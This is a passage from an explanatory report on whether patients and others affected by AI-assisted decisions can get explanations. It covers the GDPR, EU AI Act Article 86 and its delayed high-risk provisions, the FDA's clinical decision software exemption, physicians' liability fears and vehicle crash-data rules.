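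The legal distinction assumes that a doctor who makes the formal decision has really reviewed it. Experiments cast doubt on this, because doctors often accept wrong advice. Ankolekar cites a study of mammograms in which incorrect AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis. A patient can therefore lose the right to an explanation because a doctor reviewed the decision, even if the review changed nothing.

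The patient still has the ordinary right to see their personal data, regardless of who made the decision. In the Austrian case, the Court treated Dun & Bradstreet's credit profile of the woman as data she could ask for. The patient could also ask for the blood pressure reading and the score of 11, and have the reading corrected. But they would have to work out for themselves that the reading had changed the decision.

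### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, includes a right to explanation that is not limited to fully automated decisions. The right, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems that significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system, such as a hospital, must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

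An explanation under Article 86 might not have to include the reasons for the score. The hospital could write that the model ranked the patient as low risk and that the doctor relied on the ranking and a normal chest examination. That would describe the model's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but the patient still wouldn't know why the score was 11. No court has had the chance to decide whether Article 86 requires more.

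The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems whose use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. It excludes that list's second point, on critical infrastructure. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, under the laws listed in Annex I. A program that looks for cancer in lung scans may be high-risk for this reason, but that alone doesn't entitle a patient to an explanation. Ankolekar describes the right as applying to high-risk systems in general, which is too broad.

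The patient in the example may have a stronger claim to an explanation, because Annex III lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" under essential services. A model that ranks people arriving at an emergency department plausibly fits that description. The same model used on a ward to choose who could go home probably wouldn't.

Article 86 of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set the main duties for them. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the amendment left the substance of Annex III unchanged.

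The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national governments, explains the consequence for Article 86. Until the definition of a high-risk system applies, no system legally counts as one, so the article may be in force but has no practical effect. The presentation describes the Commission's proposal, but the final regulation postpones the same sections. A patient discharged in December 2026 therefore can't rely on Article 86.

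Many patients will have to wait longer because the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts high-risk systems already on the market by the starting date unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type of product, so a copy bought by a hospital in 2029 would be exempt if the maker had sold the first one in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

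The table shows how the two rights would apply to different versions of the discharge, assuming that Article 86 has taken effect and covers the model:

| How the discharge happens | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| The program discharges the patient without a doctor | yes | only for anything the GDPR doesn't cover |
| A doctor approves whatever the program recommends | arguable, after the SCHUFA ruling | yes |
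| A doctor examines the patient and also considers the score | probably not | uncertain |

The first row follows from a clause that limits Article 86 to cases in which EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to refer mainly to the GDPR. The last row is uncertain because a recital of the AI Act describes decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, but the article omits that word. A hospital could argue that the score was only one of several considerations.

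### Software that American doctors can check

In the United States, software intended for diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, and the FDA may then have to review it before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some programs that give recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, a program must not analyse medical images or signals from a diagnostic device, and it must let professionals "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

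The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends that a company meet this condition by providing a plain-language account of the program's purpose, the patients it is for, the data it uses, how its algorithm works and how well it performed in tests. That account describes the system as a whole, but the guidance also recommends showing relevant facts about the individual patient, such as missing data. The new version is more lenient than the 2022 version towards programs that offer a single recommendation, provided that only one option is medically appropriate.

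A model that reads chest X-rays can't qualify for this exemption, however good its explanations are. The toy pneumonia model is more likely to qualify, because a doctor can follow its one-line formula and check the blood pressure on the screen against the patient's chart. But the FDA also considers whether the doctor would have time to do this, and in an emergency department they may not. The Sepsis ImmunoScore reached the market through FDA authorisation instead.

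A company can therefore sell a black box if it passes the FDA's review. The exemption gives companies a reason to make recommendations checkable but doesn't require it. It also gives the discharged patient no right to an explanation, even if the doctor had one on the screen.

### What doctors fear

A harmed patient may sue the doctor for malpractice, and the model's explanations could then become evidence. Mansi and Riedl interviewed ten physicians, most still in training, about a hypothetical program that recommends drug doses and gives reasons (*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, 2025).

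All ten worried that doctors would rely on the program without thinking, which could amount to negligence. One imagined a doctor who treats a patient for acid reflux, as the computer suggests, and misses a heart attack. Another said the prescribing doctor was still fully responsible, and felt safer after speaking to a specialist or documenting a specialist's notes. Some were unsure whether an AI recommendation would give similar protection.

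The physicians also worried about rejecting the program's advice. One wondered what would happen in a lawsuit if the records showed that they had rejected a recommendation because it didn't match the guidelines. A lawyer might ask which guidelines the physician meant and how well they knew them. Even so, most of the physicians said they would ignore the program whenever it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. Mansi and Riedl warn that doctors who do this would only confirm what they already believed. They would also lose the program's help when they had missed something.

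An explanation might persuade a doctor to reconsider, but it can also make the doctor distrust the program. One physician said they would doubt everything else on the screen if the program's reasons left out a known risk of a drug. The physicians generally judged the display as a whole, including parts the researchers had told them did not come from AI.

These interviews can't show what courts will decide, and ten people are too few to show how common such fears are. Mansi and Riedl also cite research showing that doctors often misjudge their legal risk but still change how they practise in response to it. The law is unsettled. The American Medical Association argued in 2019 that doctors should not bear full liability when an autonomous system makes a diagnosis they wouldn't be comfortable making themselves. Several legal scholars would divide responsibility among doctors, developers and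 others.

The first argument would be little help to the doctor in the example, because the program only ranked the patient and the doctor made the decision. An explanation on the screen could make the doctor's legal position worse. If it listed normal blood pressure as the main reason for the low score, the patient's lawyer could ask why the doctor hadn't measured it again. Without that explanation, the doctor could more easily argue that they had no way of knowing what the score depended on.

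### Crash reports and recorders

Existing vehicle rules give investigators data about crashes but contain little about the reasons for a system's decisions. A 2021 order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems, the most serious within five days. The reports cover details such as the place, the speed and any injuries, and briefly describe what happened. If a manufacturer installs a crash recorder, a separate US regulation requires it to store certain data, including speed and braking just before impact. The EU requires such recorders in new cars.

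United Nations Regulation 157 comes closer to requiring a reason. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The car must log when the system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. It must also log the type of cause for each prompt, such as a system failure or an absent driver. An investigator could learn from this log that a failure led to the prompt, but not why a neural network mistook a pedestrian for a bicycle.

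The AI Act doesn't add a right to explanation for vehicles covered by EU approval laws. The Act lists those laws in Section B of Annex I, and in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, only a few of its articles apply to products under that section. Those articles don't include Article 86, which contains the right to explanation.

Regulators can still ask for reasons after something has gone wrong. When NHTSA investigates a possible defect, it can order a company to hand over its records and answer questions, including why a car behaved as it did. An injured pedestrian doesn't have that power and would generally have to sue to get the same information.
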